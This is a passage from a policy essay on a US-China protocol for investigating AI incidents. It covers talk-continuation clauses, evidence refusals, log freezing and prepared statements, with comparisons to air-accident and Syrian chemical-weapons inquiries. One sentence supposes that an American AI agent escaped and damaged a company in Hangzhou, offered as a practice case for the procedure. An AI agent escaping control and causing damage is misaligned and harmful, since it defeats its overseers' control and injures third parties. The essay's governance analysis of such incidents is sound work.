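Chile would get the least from this. It would receive a technical explanation of the deaths that named no culprit, and it might start its own criminal inquiry, which the protocol could not prevent and should not try to. Washington and Beijing would exchange usable information about the incident for 60 days, and they would have a reason to hold the talks on day 40. The timetable is optimistic, because Annex 13 allows up to 60 days just for comments on a draft and asks for a final report within 12 months if possible.

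### Clauses that keep talks going

A general promise to keep talking would not last long after deaths in a hospital. Narrower clauses have a better chance.

The two governments could exempt the incident line from any suspension. They could also fix the dates of AI talks a year ahead, so that each meeting takes place unless one side cancels it in writing and gives a reason. A channel can lapse merely because officials fail to agree on a date, as happened after Geneva, whereas a written cancellation makes a named official responsible for the decision. Both governments would agree not to cancel or postpone AI talks because of an incident until 30 days after the report on it, with an absolute limit of, say, 90 days. Delegates would leave the incident to the investigators and work through their ordinary agenda.

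A government would insist on exceptions that leave it free to block servers, warn the public and defend itself. Criminal charges are the hardest point, since the American charges of 2014 ended the cyber working group. An American president can't properly order prosecutors to drop a case for diplomatic reasons, and delaying one would look bad in Congress. China could instead agree that charges against private persons are not grounds for leaving the talks. This would cover charges against the contractor or the renter, but not against an official.

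Neither government could enforce these clauses, but they might make it easier for a leader to defend continuing the talks. A president who would otherwise have to justify sitting down with a suspected attacker could say that the talks were continuing under an agreement both countries made before anybody knew who the victim would be. Even a government that was fairly sure of the other's guilt would then have a reason to wait.

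The clauses also apply only to the incident. A government that wanted to leave the talks could cite an arms sale to Taiwan instead, and no one could prove that this was a pretext.

### Would a guilty government take part?

A protocol agreed in advance probably could not fully stop a government from withholding evidence. The government could approve it in quiet times and then, after an incident, say that the relevant logs were missing. Annex 13, which covers air accident investigations, partly addresses the problem of a government that doesn't respond. If the country where a crash happened does not investigate, another involved country may ask to take over, and if it gets no reply within 30 days, it should proceed with whatever information it has. It still has no right to enter the other country's territory. The AI protocol could let the chair proceed after three days without a reply and record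 in the report which requests each side had refused.

A government's refusal to grant access proves little at present, because innocent governments also refuse in order to avoid blame. A prior agreement would make refusals rarer but more incriminating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of guilty governments and 60% of innocent ones would refuse without a protocol. A refusal would then raise a victim's suspicion from 50% to only 60%. If a protocol cut those refusal rates to 70% and 15%, a refusal would raise suspicion from 50% to 82%. Because each refusal would be more damaging, the clause that keeps talks going should apply even when one side refuses.

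Leaving intelligence out of the inquiry helps protect secret sources, but a request to freeze one particular server in Guangzhou may still reveal that the Americans have been watching it. Washington could hide the important server by asking to freeze many at once. Without intelligence, the inquiry can seldom establish whether a ministry gave the order. In Syria, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, proving chemical attacks was also less of a problem than getting governments to accept a finding of responsibility.

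The best-supported objection is that the inquiry itself would become a source of dispute. The Fact-Finding Mission did not assign blame, yet Russia campaigned to discredit its work after it reported on an attack in the Syrian town of Douma. The website Al-Bab (2020) interpreted this partly as an attempt to undermine in advance the separate team that could name culprits. A government that expects the facts to lead to blame has reason to contest them. Washington would almost certainly use a report on an AI incident to support its own attribution, and Beijing would know that when investigators asked for logs.

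The 60-day deadline leaves less time for a campaign against the inquiry, and the split laboratories make a charge of fabrication harder to sustain. Starting with incidents that nobody finds humiliating would also help. For example, if an American AI agent escaped and damaged a company in Hangzhou, and those responsible had already come forward, the two teams could use the case to learn the procedure.

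### Cheaper protections

The two governments may be able to get much of the benefit of a joint inquiry without holding one. The simplest protection would be to put the incident line under technical agencies, separate from the trade negotiations, so that a tariff dispute would be less likely to close it. This would not stop a government from closing the line in protest, however. In August 2022, China suspended several unrelated kinds of cooperation at once.

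Unofficial talks can do the preparation. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Experts who don't speak for their governments could draft the roster, try the weight comparison on downloadable models and rehearse the Chilean case with each side holding half the logs. They could keep meeting if a real incident halted official contact, but they would have no power to make anyone preserve logs.

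Prepared statements cost almost nothing. American and Chinese diplomats spent 11 days in 2001 finding words that would free an aircrew, while a much shorter text agreed in advance could cover the first days of an AI incident:

"Our governments are in contact about the incident. Technical staff are working to limit the damage and preserve evidence. We will publish established facts when we have them."

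The statement contains no denial and no claim that the cause is unknown, so a government that privately believes it knows the culprit can still issue it. Either side can break the agreement with a single press conference.

| Protection | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate channels | Trade disputes are less likely to close the incident line | A government can still suspend everything |
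| Unofficial talks | Methods and contacts are ready beforehand | No authority over evidence |
| Prepared statements | Leaders have something to say on the first day | Leaks and speeches undo them |
| Frozen logs | Evidence survives until somebody can examine it | Needs domestic law in both countries |
| Full joint inquiry | Both sides work from the same facts | Slow, easy to obstruct and open to attack |

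Freezing logs is the part of the protocol most worth adopting on its own. It requires no accusation or transfer of data, and it helps any later inquiry, whether joint, national or criminal. The two governments could adopt it at their next meeting, along with the separate line and the prepared statement, and leave the provisions on the chair, the laboratories and the dissents until they have dealt with a few accidents together.
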